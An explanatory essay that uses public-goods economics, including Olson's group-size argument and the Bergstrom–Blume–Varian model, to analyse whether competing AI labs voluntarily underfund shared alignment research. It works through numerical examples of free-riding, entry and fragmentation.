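# Group size and the voluntary funding of alignment research by AI labs

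## Why alignment research can be a good that rival labs share

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend and not pursue other goals. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These labs compete for customers, engineers and investors, but they can learn from one another's alignment work. When one lab publishes a way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, the others can use it on their own models without paying for the research behind it. This weakens each lab's reason to fund the next paper, because a lab that waits may get the result anyway.

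Economists call goods that people share in this way public goods, and have studied for some seventy years why voluntary funding for them tends to fall short.

### Two properties of a public good

A good is non-rivalrous when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Paul Samuelson built his theory of public spending on this idea in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a Bruckner symphony, which is non-rivalrous, with a grain of rice, which is not. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added a separate test, whether anyone can keep other people from using the good. A landowner can fence a field, but a streetlight is non-excludable because the man who pays for it cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by its light.

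A public good has both properties, and national defence is the textbook case. A film in a cinema has only one, because each viewer sees the same film however many others are watching, but the cinema can turn people away at the door. Economists call this a club good.

Law and technology can move a good from one class to another. Radio broadcasts were a public good while anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude listeners. Scientific ideas are normally public goods, though a patent can make them excludable for a time. Anyone can use the idea of a steam engine, while each particular engine belongs to somebody. Similarly, an AI training method is an idea, while a trained model is an object that somebody owns.

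### A published method: Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, introduced a method called Constitutional AI in December 2022. The usual approach at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This takes thousands of human judgements. Anthropic replaced many of them with a short written list of principles, the "constitution", and the model's own judgement of whether an answer follows it. According to *Constitution or Collapse* (2025), about ten principles are enough.

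In the first stage, the lab starts with a model already trained to be helpful and gives it a prompt, often one that invites a harmful answer. It then has the model criticise its answer against a principle from the constitution and write a better one. After doing this for many prompts, the lab trains the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, an AI model judges which answers fit the principles better, a job people do in RLHF, and these judgements supply the reward for further reinforcement learning. The resulting model is much less harmful but somewhat less helpful, according to the summary in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

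Anthropic's Constitutional AI is fully non-rival, because one lab's use of the method doesn't limit another's. The Swiss AI Initiative used a similar approach for its Apertus model, with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values, and *Constitution or Collapse* re-ran the procedure on Llama 3-8B, a small model that Meta lets anyone download. Neither use made Anthropic less able to train the next Claude with the method.

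Their experiment does show that labs with equal access to a published method may not benefit from it equally. A small model writes weaker critiques and revisions, and a model trained on its own weak output can suffer "model collapse", degenerating until it is useless. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* cites the Llama experiment as an example of model collapse. A method that one lab developed on large models may be much less useful to a developer with small ones.

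Non-excludability holds only in part. Anthropic cannot take the paper back, but it could have kept the method to itself in 2022, and it did not publish everything that goes into its product. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes two models trained with the method exactly as published, one on Anthropic's own constitution and one on principles gathered from the public. The researchers also compared both with Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size, architecture and pretraining data. They treated this comparison only as a rough check, because Claude Instant had product-related features that might have confounded it. Some of what went into the commercial model therefore lay outside the published method.

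Rivals can use anywhere from none to all of what a lab learns from its alignment research. The arithmetic is simplest when they can use all of it.

### Why neither of two labs pays

Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to spend one unit of resources on alignment research that both can use. Each unit spent produces research worth 0.7 units to each lab. If both labs spend a unit, each gets research worth 1.4, a net gain of 0.4. If only A does, A loses 0.3 and B gains 0.7. Each cell of the table gives A's result first, then B's.

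| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 0.4, 0.4 | −0.3, 0.7 |
| **A does not pay** | 0.7, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

In the table, if B pays, A gets 0.4 by paying and 0.7 by not paying. If B does not pay, A gets −0.3 by paying and 0 by not paying. Either way, A is 0.3 better off not paying, and the same is true of B. Neither pays, so both get 0, although each would get 0.4 if both paid.

The outcome in which neither lab pays is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Both labs would be better off if both paid, but that is not an equilibrium, since either lab could raise its pay-off from 0.4 to 0.7 by withdrawing. Free-riding means contributing less, or nothing, because you already benefit from others' contributions. It does not require malice or short-sightedness, and better information would not prevent it,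 because a lab that was certain its rival would pay would still do better by keeping its money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with two neighbours, Bob and Sally, and a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they share the cost, each gets a pay-off of 25. If one pays alone, the one who pays gets −50 and the other gets 100. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the labs' case.

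The problem arises when research is worth less than its cost to any one lab but more than its cost to the labs together, as it is at 0.7 each. If the research were worth 1.2 to the lab that funds it, that lab would pay for it whatever its rival did, and the rival's gain would be a harmless side effect. If it were worth 0.4 to each, the two labs together would value it at 0.8, less than it costs, and funding it would not be in their joint interest.

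### How much funding would be enough

In practice, labs choose how much research to fund, not just whether to fund it, and each additional unit normally adds less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that once the two labs have funded a total of G units, one more is worth 1.6 − 0.1 × G to each of them. A unit still costs 1.

| Total funded so far | Worth of one more unit to each lab | Worth to both together |
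|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A lab that looks only to its own benefit stops paying when another unit is worth exactly its cost, which happens at a total of 6. At 9 the labs are in the position of the earlier example: the next unit is worth 0.7 to each, neither will buy it, and both would be better off if they split the bill. Only at 11 does another unit cease to be worth buying for the two of them together. That is the efficient level, the total at which the labs' marginal benefits, added up, equal the marginal cost:

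*MB*<sub>A</sub>(G) + *MB*<sub>B</sub>(G) = *MC*

When people buy a private good such as rice, each buyer compares the price with their own benefit, and the market gets the quantity right because nobody else can eat the same grain. Every user benefits from the same unit of a shared good, so the right quantity depends on their combined benefit. Labs that fund research voluntarily each consider only their own benefit, so in the example funding stops at 6, although 11 would serve both labs best.

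A total of 11 is still too low for society as a whole, because it counts only the benefits to the two labs, and people who will never train a model also gain when AI systems behave as intended. If each unit were worth a further 0.4 to the public, the best total would rise from 11 to 13. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related shortfall that can arise without rival labs. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it, and it may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value its safety work creates downstream. In the same model, competition among the downstream firms generally pushes their safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. How far a company underspends therefore depends on who captures the benefit, and competition can push spending up or down.

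### Who describes AI safety as a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, March 2025), argues that markets may provide too little AI safety because companies bear its costs privately and cannot fully capture its benefits. Companies can then underinvest because they know that others' safety work will protect them too. According to the paper, knowledge from safety research often behaves like a public good, since it eventually influences practice across the field even if intellectual property rules restrict it for a while. The computing power, funding and specialist staff needed to produce that knowledge, however, are rivalrous and excludable. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep them private. The paper argues by analogy with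 climate and public health and does not estimate the size of the shortfall in AI safety.

Trout (2025) reaches a similar view by a different argument in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, which examines whether compulsory insurance could make frontier AI companies more careful. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research. He starts from a regular finding in economics that the benefits of intangible assets, such as algorithms, spill over to other firms more than those of physical assets. He adds that a lab must pay the full cost of exploratory research up front, before it knows whether the work will succeed, while a rival can copy the result without paying for the failed attempts. He infers that the industry probably supplies too little exploratory safety research, which he describes as "essentially a public good".

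Trout applies this argument to only some safety work. His example of an exception is RLHF, published in 2017, which many firms have refined step by step and which remains central to current systems. He also expects companies to work hard on faults that customers notice, such as chatbots making things up, because a firm that fixed this would win business from its rivals. In the terms of the two-lab example, the private value of that work is above 1. The free-rider argument applies to research into rare and catastrophic failures, where a breakthrough may never increase sales. His evidence for neglect includes a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. The survey measures opinion, and it cannot separate the effects of free-riding, haste and disagreement about the risks.

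In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Juvshik then argued in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* that companies could also free-ride on such a pause, pulling ahead by continuing to train while benefiting from the others' restraint. Pausing differs from funding alignment research because a lab that pauses loses ground to its rivals, whereas a lab that funds research gives them something they can use.

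### Who counts as a frontier developer

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report from November, lists four leading companies, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which together had 44 major models in 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* covers a July safety ranking of nine companies, those four plus xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral.

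The total depends on the criteria for counting a company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed six firms in mid-2025, including Amazon and Microsoft, but this industry body admits companies that deploy frontier models at scale as well as those that develop them, and it also requires a commitment to safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document on how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. The set of companies also changes over time. Shivam (2026) reports in *AI in 2026* that Amazon released an open-weight model of its own in 2026 and that Microsoft put money into building its own models. Expanding the list from four companies to nine also adds several firms far smaller than Google, which makes the group more unequal.

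As more labs enter, total funding for alignment research could grow, or each newcomer could give the others another reason to hold back. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of the efficient level. The example with two identical labs cannot show who pays when one lab is many times richer than another, because any division of the first six units is an equilibrium, including one in which a single lab pays for all of them. A further question is whether total spending on alignment research changes when resources pass from one lab to another, through an investment or a tax.

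## Olson's argument that larger groups provide less

Before the 1960s, social scientists commonly assumed that people who share an interest will act together to further it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that this does not follow, even when everyone in the group is rational and agrees about the goal. Suppose ten thousand farmers know they would all gain if the government supported the price of wheat. A farmer who sends money to a lobby gets back only a small share of the gain, and he would get that share without sending anything. Olson treated the state as a hard test of the argument because few organisations can call on as much loyalty, and he wrote that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions.

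### The whole cost against a fraction of the gain

Olson's members each compare the whole cost of what they contribute with their own fraction of what the group gains. One of his examples is a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Write T for the rebate per dollar of property, S for the total value of the group's property, and F for the fraction of it that one owner holds. The group gains S × T, and the owner gains F × S × T. Lobbying costs C, which rises with the rebate. An owner acting alone would pay for a larger rebate up to the point where

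F × S = dC/dT

The right-hand side is the cost of raising the rebate a little further. The best rebate for the group is the one at which S alone equals that cost. An owner with a tenth of the property therefore stops paying when a further rise costs only a tenth of what it is worth to the group.

This gives the amount she would buy if she bought any. The first unit of a collective good is often expensive, because somebody has to set up an office and hire a lawyer, so she may buy none. Olson's condition for her to buy is that her fraction of the group's gain exceeds the cost divided by that gain. If a campaign costs $50,000 and saves the group $1 million, an owner with 6% of the property gains by paying for all of it, but an owner with 4% does not.

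Olson argues that the owners' separate purchases do not add up to the right total, even though their fractions add up to one, because whatever one owner obtains also goes to all the others. Once the owner with the largest fraction has bought as much as she wants, nobody else has a reason to buy more.

### Three claims that often run together

Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". People have read at least three claims into his argument, and each claim needs its own name.

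The *shortfall claim* is that a larger group falls further below the efficient level. Olson states this outright, and it follows because F shrinks as the group grows.

The *total claim* is that a larger group provides less of the good. Olson more carefully wrote that a larger group is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount, which concerns the chance of getting any of the good at all. A larger shortfall is easily mistaken for a smaller total, but a group can fall further short either by providing less or by needing more.

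The *burden claim* is that the member with the most to gain bears a disproportionate share of the cost, because it goes on buying the good after the others have stopped. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and added in a footnote that he meant no moral judgement by the word. He also considered whether the large member could get the small ones to pay more by threatening to cut its own contribution. They have little reason to believe the threat, because carrying it out would hurt the large member more than it would hurt them. Inequality also has a benefit in this account, since a group with one very interested member comes closer to providing the optimal amount of the good than a group of equals.

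### What happens when newcomers dilute the benefit

A small example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose a total of G units of alignment research is worth 2v√G to a lab and costs G, where v measures how much the lab has at stake. One more unit is then worth v/√G to the lab and costs 1, so the lab wants more until G reaches v². A lab with v = 6 would fund 36 units by itself.

If n labs each have a stake of 6, each still wants a total of 36 and no more, so the total stays at 36. If they share the bill equally, each pays 36/n. The efficient level rises to 36n², because each extra unit benefits more labs.

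In the other version, the labs share a fixed benefit of 6, so each has a stake of only 6/n. The total then falls to (6/n)². The efficient level stays at 36 because the stakes still add up to 6.

| Number of labs | Undivided benefit: total | Each lab pays | Efficient level | Divided benefit: total | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 144 | 9 | 36 |
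| 3 | 36 | 12 | 324 | 4 | 36 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 1,296 | 1 | 36 |

The claim that larger groups fall further short of the efficient level holds whether or not newcomers dilute the benefit. Six labs provide one thirty-sixth of that level in both cases. The claim that larger groups provide less in total holds only when newcomers dilute the benefit. A growing shortfall doesn't necessarily make the members worse off. With an undivided benefit, a lone lab has a net gain of 36, while each of six labs has a net gain of 66 because it gets the same research for a sixth of the price. At the efficient level, each of the six would have a net gain of 216.

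For the burden claim, suppose one of the six labs has a stake of 8 and the benefit is undivided. That lab wants a total of 64. At 64, one more unit is worth only 0.75 to each of the others, less than it costs, so they pay nothing. The lab with the larger stake pays the whole 64 and has a net gain of 64, while each of the other five gains 96 for free. Olson measured a member's size by its stake in the good, so this example doesn't cover labs that differ in their budgets.

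In Olson's equation, adding owners dilutes each owner's incentive only if S stays fixed. With a tax rebate, S grows too. If ten more owners with similar houses join a group of ten, each owner's F falls by half, but S doubles. F × S is the value of her own house, which has not changed, so neither has the rebate she would pay for. S does stay fixed in some of Olson's other illustrations. Partners who split a firm's earnings each get less when another partner joins, and producers who collude on a higher price have a limited volume of sales to share out.

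### The critics, and Olson's reply

Olson considered the undivided case in a long footnote. He imagined a good so cheap that any one member of a small group would buy it alone, then let millions of people join while the cost stayed the same. The good would still be provided. He called this possibility "surely empirically trivial" and gave two reasons for setting it aside. First, a large group in this position is hardly acting in its common interest, since the best amount grows with every newcomer while the original buyer buys no more (36 against 1,296 in the table). Second, he offered the empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want usually cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit, so nobody would buy them alone. Olson thus gives up the total claim in his first reason, keeping only the shortfall claim, and in his second he makes the total claim depend on how expensive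 the good is.

In 1974 the political scientist John Chamberlin challenged Olson's claim about the total. He asked how a member responds when the rest of the group gives one more unit. According to Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, he called the good inferior if the member cuts back by a full unit or more, normal if it cuts back by less, and superior if it gives more than before. With a normal good, the other members' cutbacks only partly cancel a newcomer's contribution, so each member gives less than it would in a smaller group but the total rises. The example above is at the edge of Chamberlin's inferior category, because each lab cuts back by exactly one unit for each unit the others give, so the total stays at 36. Labs with limited budgets need not behave this way, as the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model shows.

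Esteban and Ray list the economist Martin McGuire, who also published in 1974, among those who argued that Olson's result depends on members having to divide the good. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, say that Chamberlin and McGuire showed that voluntary funding is inefficient, but that the two were inconclusive about how the number of contributors affects the degree of efficiency. These readings are compatible because total funding can rise with each new contributor while the efficient level rises faster.

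The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) later asked, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, whether a good costs more to provide when more people share it. Olson's argument holds for goods that do, such as computer terminals that a university department keeps in a shared room. They calculate that in a department of ten, a $500 terminal improves the buyer's own access by a tenth, so it is worth buying only if she values full access at more than $5,000. In a department of a hundred, she would have to value it at more than $50,000.

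Their opposite case is a computer centre that wants a link to an international network. The fee is the same however many people use the link, and one user has to pay all of it from a research grant. If one user in a hundred has both the money and the interest, a centre with ten users has about a 10% chance of getting connected. With a hundred users the chance is about 60%, and with a thousand it is close to certain. A larger group can also need fewer contributors. Suppose a program costs $125 and users are willing to give $5 on average. If all would give the same amount, it takes 25 contributors in a group of any size. If the amounts vary, it takes 20 in a group of a hundred but only 16 in a group of ten thousand, because the larger group has more people willing to give well above the average.

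Oliver and Marwell complain that Olson never discussed how goods with a fixed cost would affect his argument. That is a little unfair, given the footnote, though he did give the case little room. They also point to studies from around 1970 in which the size of a city's Black population best predicted riots, and the size of a student body best predicted campus protests. These studies measure how much collective action occurred, so they bear on the total claim but not on the shortfall claim. Oliver and Marwell's argument also assumes that a larger group has more resources. It therefore covers entry, where a new lab arrives with its own resources, but not fragmentation, where more labs divide the same resources.

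Esteban and Ray dispute the claim that larger groups provide less in total, even when members must divide the benefit. In their model, several groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. The effect of group size depends on how fast the cost of effort rises as a member gives more. If a group that divides a fixed prize doubles in size, each member stands to gain half as much but also has to give only half as much to keep the group's total unchanged. If cost rises with the square of effort, the cost of the last unit given also halves, so the group's total stays the same. If cost rises more steeply than that, the larger group gives more in total and wins more often, even though its members have to divide the whole prize. When part of the prize is undivided, a less steep rise in cost is enough. Olson's result is guaranteed at every group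 size only when the prize is wholly divided and the cost of each further unit never rises.

That last condition describes a lab that can raise as much money as it likes at a constant price and hire alignment researchers at the going salary. It fits badly if the lab has to pull its few best people away from product work, since each one is harder to spare than the last. If, in the undivided example, a lab that gives x units instead bears a cost of x²/2, a lone lab provides 3.3 units and six labs provide 10.9 between them, because six labs each doing a little costs less than one lab doing a lot. The contest in Esteban and Ray's model fits less well, as labs that fund alignment research are not a team competing with another team for a prize. They also find that each member of a larger group ends up worse off when the group has to divide the whole prize, whether or not the group's chance of winning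 rises.

### Which reading suits alignment research

Olson noticed that firms seeking a higher price for the same product want rivals to leave the market, because only so many units will sell at that price. When the same firms lobby for a tax cut, they want as many allies as they can get. He called the higher price an "exclusive" collective good and the tax cut an "inclusive" one, and stressed that the difference depends on the group's goal, not on who its members are.

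A published alignment method such as Constitutional AI is an inclusive good. A small developer may have to spend money adapting the method to its models, but this adds nothing to the costs of the lab that published it. The knowledge is not divided among its users, so the claim that larger groups provide less in total does not carry over to alignment research.

A lab's benefit from the knowledge can still shrink as labs are added. Suppose alignment research benefits a lab mainly by preventing an accident that would lead governments to restrict the sale of AI models, which would make each lab lose revenue. If six labs evenly split a market that one lab used to have, each has a sixth as much revenue to protect, and Olson's divided case applies even though all six can read the same papers. The benefit shrinks less if the new labs bring in customers who would not otherwise have paid for AI. And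 if the accident is bad enough to kill people, the people who run a lab have a stake in avoiding it that does not depend on their market share.

The realistic case is probably a mixture. If each lab keeps half of the stake of 6 in full and the labs divide the other half among themselves, total research falls from 36 with one lab to 20.25 with two, 16 with three and 12.25 with six. More labs still mean less research, but the total never falls below 9, whereas in Olson's divided case it falls toward zero.

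### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

In the examples so far, every lab would fund some research even if it were alone. Olson's three types of group include cases where no member would. A *privileged* group has at least one member who would gain from paying for the good alone. In an *intermediate* group, no member would, but the group is small enough that members notice whether the others are paying. A *latent* group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone.

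If the undivided example also includes a start-up cost of 50, say for building a research team, a lab acting alone would pay 86 for research worth 72 to it, so the group is no longer privileged. Two labs splitting the bill would pay 43 each and gain 29 each. If each expects the other to pay, neither gains by pulling out, since the project would collapse. But if neither expects the other to pay, neither will start. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, which is what Olson meant when he called the result in such groups indeterminate. With six labs, any two could fund the project and the other four would benefit for free, so each lab would like to be one of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup that would gain by providing the good for everybody has a collective action problem of its own.

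Olson classified groups by what members can notice about one another's contributions, which depends on the information they have. Rival labs can easily see a published paper, but they may not see a lab quietly moving researchers from alignment to product work. To that extent, four to twelve frontier labs can have the free-rider problem of a large group, although they are far too few to be a latent group by headcount.

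The labs may be a privileged group for one project and an intermediate group for another. They are privileged for work that pays for itself in sales, such as fixing faults that customers notice. For research on rare and catastrophic failures, the answer depends on whether at least one lab cares enough to pay for it alone. Oliver and Marwell's argument favors larger groups here, because they are more likely to include such a lab. If each lab had a one-in-five chance of caring that much, the chance that at least one would is 59% among four labs and 87% among nine. This assumes that the labs' attitudes are independent, which is doubtful because they hire from the same pool of researchers and answer to similar investors.

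Olson's evidence that small groups act better is weaker than his theory. He cites a study of a bank in which subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But the bank's secretary explained that the bank set committee size by purpose, keeping committees small when it expected action and making them larger when it wanted opinions.

Olson argued that latent groups act only when somebody supplies *selective incentives*, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member has contributed. Examples include the penalties behind taxes and compulsory union membership, and benefits that only paying members receive. The incentive must be worth more to the member than the member's share of the cost. Smaller groups can sometimes act without one, but it would help them too. In the two-lab example, where a unit of research costs 1 and is worth 0.7 to each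 lab, any private reward above 0.3 would make a lab pay whatever its rival does. A lab might get that much from becoming more attractive to the researchers it wants to hire, from access to results that an industry body shares only with contributors, or from avoiding a regulator's fine.

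## What happens to funding when equal labs are added

In the examples above, a lab could spend as much as it liked, at a constant or rising cost. Real labs have budgets, and money they spend on alignment research is not available for other uses. The standard model of voluntary funding with limited budgets is the BBV model, from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). Faias and colleagues list household decisions, military alliances, global environmental problems and open-source software among its applications. When labs are identical, the effect of adding more of them on total funding depends on where the newcomers' money comes from.

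### How a lab divides its budget

Suppose a lab has a budget w, which it divides between private use x and a contribution g to alignment research that every lab can use. Private use covers whatever benefits only the lab itself, such as product work, computing power for its next model and returns to its investors. All the labs' contributions add up to a total, G. The lab chooses the split that maximises

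(1 − a) ln x + a ln G

The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time a quantity doubles, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the lab cares about alignment. The lab controls only its own contribution and takes the others' as given.

Moving one more unit from private use to research costs the lab (1 − a)/x and gains it a/G. The lab stops when the two are equal, which happens at

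x = kG, where k = (1 − a)/a

With a = 0.1, k is 9. A contributing lab therefore keeps nine units for itself for every unit of research that exists, whoever paid for it. Its contribution is what remains of its budget, w − kG. Adding this up over n labs with the same budget gives G = nw − nkG, so

G = nw/(1 + nk) and g = w/(1 + nk)

*Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (Prajapati, 2025) derives the same formula for roommates who divide ten hours a week between reading and cleaning a shared room. Their concern for cleanliness is one third, which makes k equal 2, so each of n roommates cleans for 10/(1 + 2n) hours.

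At the efficient level of shared research, the labs' marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. One more unit of research is worth x/(kG) units of private use to each lab. For n labs, these benefits sum to 1 when x = kG/n, and combining this with the labs' total budget gives G = a × nw. With a = 0.1, the labs would jointly do best by putting a tenth of the industry's resources into shared research, however many labs there are.

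### How a lab responds to the others' money

When other labs fund research, a lab is in much the same position as if it had received extra income. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, call the sum of a player's own budget and everybody else's contributions the player's "full income". A lab with a budget of 100 and a = 0.1 wants total research equal to a tenth of its full income. If the others give nothing, it pays for 10 units itself. If they give 4, its full income is 104, it wants 10.4 units in all, and it pays for the missing 6.4. In general, it contributes

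g = 10 − 0.9 × (the others' contributions)

or nothing, if that number is negative. Each unit from the others leads the lab to cut its own contribution by 0.9. This is the free-riding response, and in Chamberlin's terms it makes the research a normal good.

Suppose one lab with a budget of 100 is funding 10 units of research alone when a second lab with the same budget arrives. The newcomer benefits from those 10 units without paying for them, so it adds only 1. The first lab then cuts its contribution to 9.1, the newcomer raises its own to 1.81, and they keep adjusting until each pays 5.26. Total funding falls from 11 after the newcomer's first contribution to 10.53 at the end.

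Labs may not reach the equilibrium smoothly. If five labs start from zero and decide simultaneously, each gives 10. Each then sees 40 units from the others and cuts its contribution to zero, and in the next round they all give 10 again. If they revise their plans one at a time, they settle. Both cases assume that each lab knows what the others are spending. Barbieri and Malueg, who study the BBV model without that assumption, note that economists understand the model well under full information but less well without it.

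### Adding up each lab's share

Working out how each of ten labs responds to the other nine is unwieldy, so Cornes and Hartley start from the total contribution, G. A lab's replacement function gives the amount it would be willing to contribute if the total, including its own contribution, were G. The name comes from the fact that if somebody removed that amount from the total, the lab would choose to put the same amount back. In the example, the function is 100 − 9G. A total G is an equilibrium if the amounts all the labs would contribute at that total add up to G.

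| Total G | One lab's share | Two labs' shares | Five labs' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 10.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 27.5 |
| 10.87 | 2.17 | 4.35 | 10.87 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Total funding is 10 with one lab, 10.53 with two and 10.87 with five. However many equal labs are added, the total stays between 10, the amount a lab would fund by itself, and 11.11, the total at which a lab stops contributing. Cornes and Hartley call these amounts the lab's standalone value and dropout value.

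The method also works for labs with different budgets or preferences, since it only requires adding up more curves. It assumes that a lab is always better off with more private use or more research, that a unit of research costs the same for everyone, and that the total is the plain sum of the contributions. It also assumes that both goods are normal, meaning that a lab with more resources wants more of each. Each lab's share then falls as the total rises, so the sum of the shares also falls and can equal the total at only one value of the total.

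The BBV model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, with one total and one set of contributing labs. The theorem dates from 1986. Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser independently told the three economists that the theorem was right but its original proof was wrong. In *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1992) replied that they preferred to call the proof "unduly opaque rather than wrong", and published a clearer one.

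The new proof is a short argument by contradiction. Suppose the same labs could be in equilibrium at a total of 8 and also at a total of 10. Each lab that contributes at 10 would want less private use at 8, because there is less research, so it would give more than it does at 10. These labs' contributions alone would then exceed 10, which is impossible if the total is 8.

The result can fail if the public good is not normal. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) presents a case with two contributors and three equilibria, in which the public good is inferior, meaning that people want less of it as they get richer. Each contributor then cuts back by more than a unit for every unit the other gives, so either could end up paying alone. A lab is unlikely to want less alignment research in the world because its budget has grown, so this exception probably matters little here.

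### New labs that bring their own money

Under entry, each new lab brings its own budget, here 100.

| Labs | Each lab gives | Total | Efficient total | Share of efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 5.26 | 10.53 | 20 | 53% |
| 3 | 3.57 | 10.71 | 30 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.17 | 10.87 | 50 | 22% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 10.99 | 100 | 11% |

The total rises with each new lab, contrary to the claim that larger groups provide less, but it rises very little. Ten labs with ten times the money fund only 10% more research than one lab does, and the total stays below 11.11 however many labs are added. Most of the added money goes to private use, because the new labs keep most of it and the older labs contribute less when others join. The first lab keeps 90 for itself when it is alone and 98.9 when it is one of ten.

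It is easy to lose sight of the total while watching each lab's contribution shrink. Prajapati observes that each roommate's cleaning approaches zero as the household grows, and concludes that large households live in a mess. But on his own formula the room gets cleaner. One person cleans for 3.33 hours, two for 4 hours between them and three for 4.29, with 5 hours as the ceiling. The household falls further and further below what would suit it best, which is 3.33 hours from each person at any size. (His worked example for three people puts the best amount at 2.5 hours each, but this is a slip, and his general formula is right.)

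Labs are better off in a larger group, as long as they don't compete. Going from one lab to five is worth as much to the first lab as an 8.7% increase in both its private use and the research available. If the five then moved to the efficient level of funding, each would gain about another 8%.

Adding equal labs can raise total funding more when the labs care more about the public good. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − a) times what one lab would fund alone, where a is the share of weight each lab puts on the public good. With a = 0.1, adding labs can raise the total by at most about 11%. Lecture slides from Harvard University use an example with twice as much weight on private use as on the public good, so a is one third. Slides from Bocconi University have an example with responses that fit the same weights. Two people with 100 each give 20 each, while one alone would give 33.3. Their total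 of 40 is 20% more than one person would give, and the ceiling of 50 is 50% more. If labs care little about alignment research, as is the worry, adding more of them raises funding by almost nothing.

Extra money raises research funding far more when it goes to existing labs than when it comes with new ones. If five labs' budgets each double from 100 to 200, total research funding also doubles, from 10.87 to 21.74. If the same extra 500 comes from adding five new labs, the total rises only to 10.99. Extra money for existing labs also has less effect when there are many of them. Cornes and Hartley calculate this effect for contributors who would each spend half of any extra full income on the public good. One more dollar of income among ten such contributors raises the total by only an eleventh of a dollar, and among a hundred by less than a cent.

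### The same money divided among more labs

For fragmentation, suppose that the labs divide a fixed 300 units equally. The total is then 300/(1 + 9n).

| Labs | Budget of each | Each lab gives | Total | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 150 | 7.89 | 15.79 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 3.57 | 10.71 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.30 | 6.52 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 3.30 | 30 |

Splitting one lab into two equal labs nearly halves research funding, although the industry has as much money as before. A single lab that withdraws a unit from research bears the whole loss. After the split, the lab that withdraws the unit keeps all of it for private use, while both labs lose the research it would have funded. Each lab therefore has a reason to withdraw money until its own private spending is again nine times total research funding.

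Under fragmentation, total funding is the same percentage of the efficient level as under entry at each number of labs, falling from 53% with two labs to 11% with ten. Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of the efficient level therefore holds in both cases. His claim that they provide less in total holds only under fragmentation, because entry raises the total. The effect of having more labs depends on how they are added, so it can't be predicted from the number of labs alone.

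Fragmentation and entry change the total in opposite directions whenever both goods are normal, the labs are alike and all of them contribute, so the difference does not come from the choice of 0.1 or 300. Cornes and Hartley write the shares of all contributors as the sum of their budgets minus the sum of the private use they want at a given total. Fragmentation adds another lab's private use but no new budget, so the total has to fall. Entry also adds a budget, and the total rises because a contributor's budget is larger than its private use.

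### Newcomers that take some of their money from other labs

Most arrivals fall between the two cases. Five labs with 100 each fund 10.87 of research in total and keep 97.83 each. A sixth lab with the same preferences would also want to keep 97.83 at that level of funding, so its arrival raises total funding only if it adds more than 97.83 to the industry's resources. If it has a budget of 100 and more than 2.17 of that would otherwise have gone to the other five, total funding falls.

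The gain from entry is small and easily lost. If all of the sixth lab's money is new, the total rises from 10.87 to 10.91. If half of it comes out of the others' budgets, the total falls to 10, and if all of it does, the total falls to 9.09. A newcomer that draws even a few percent of its revenue or investment away from existing labs reduces total funding, as a split does, but by less.

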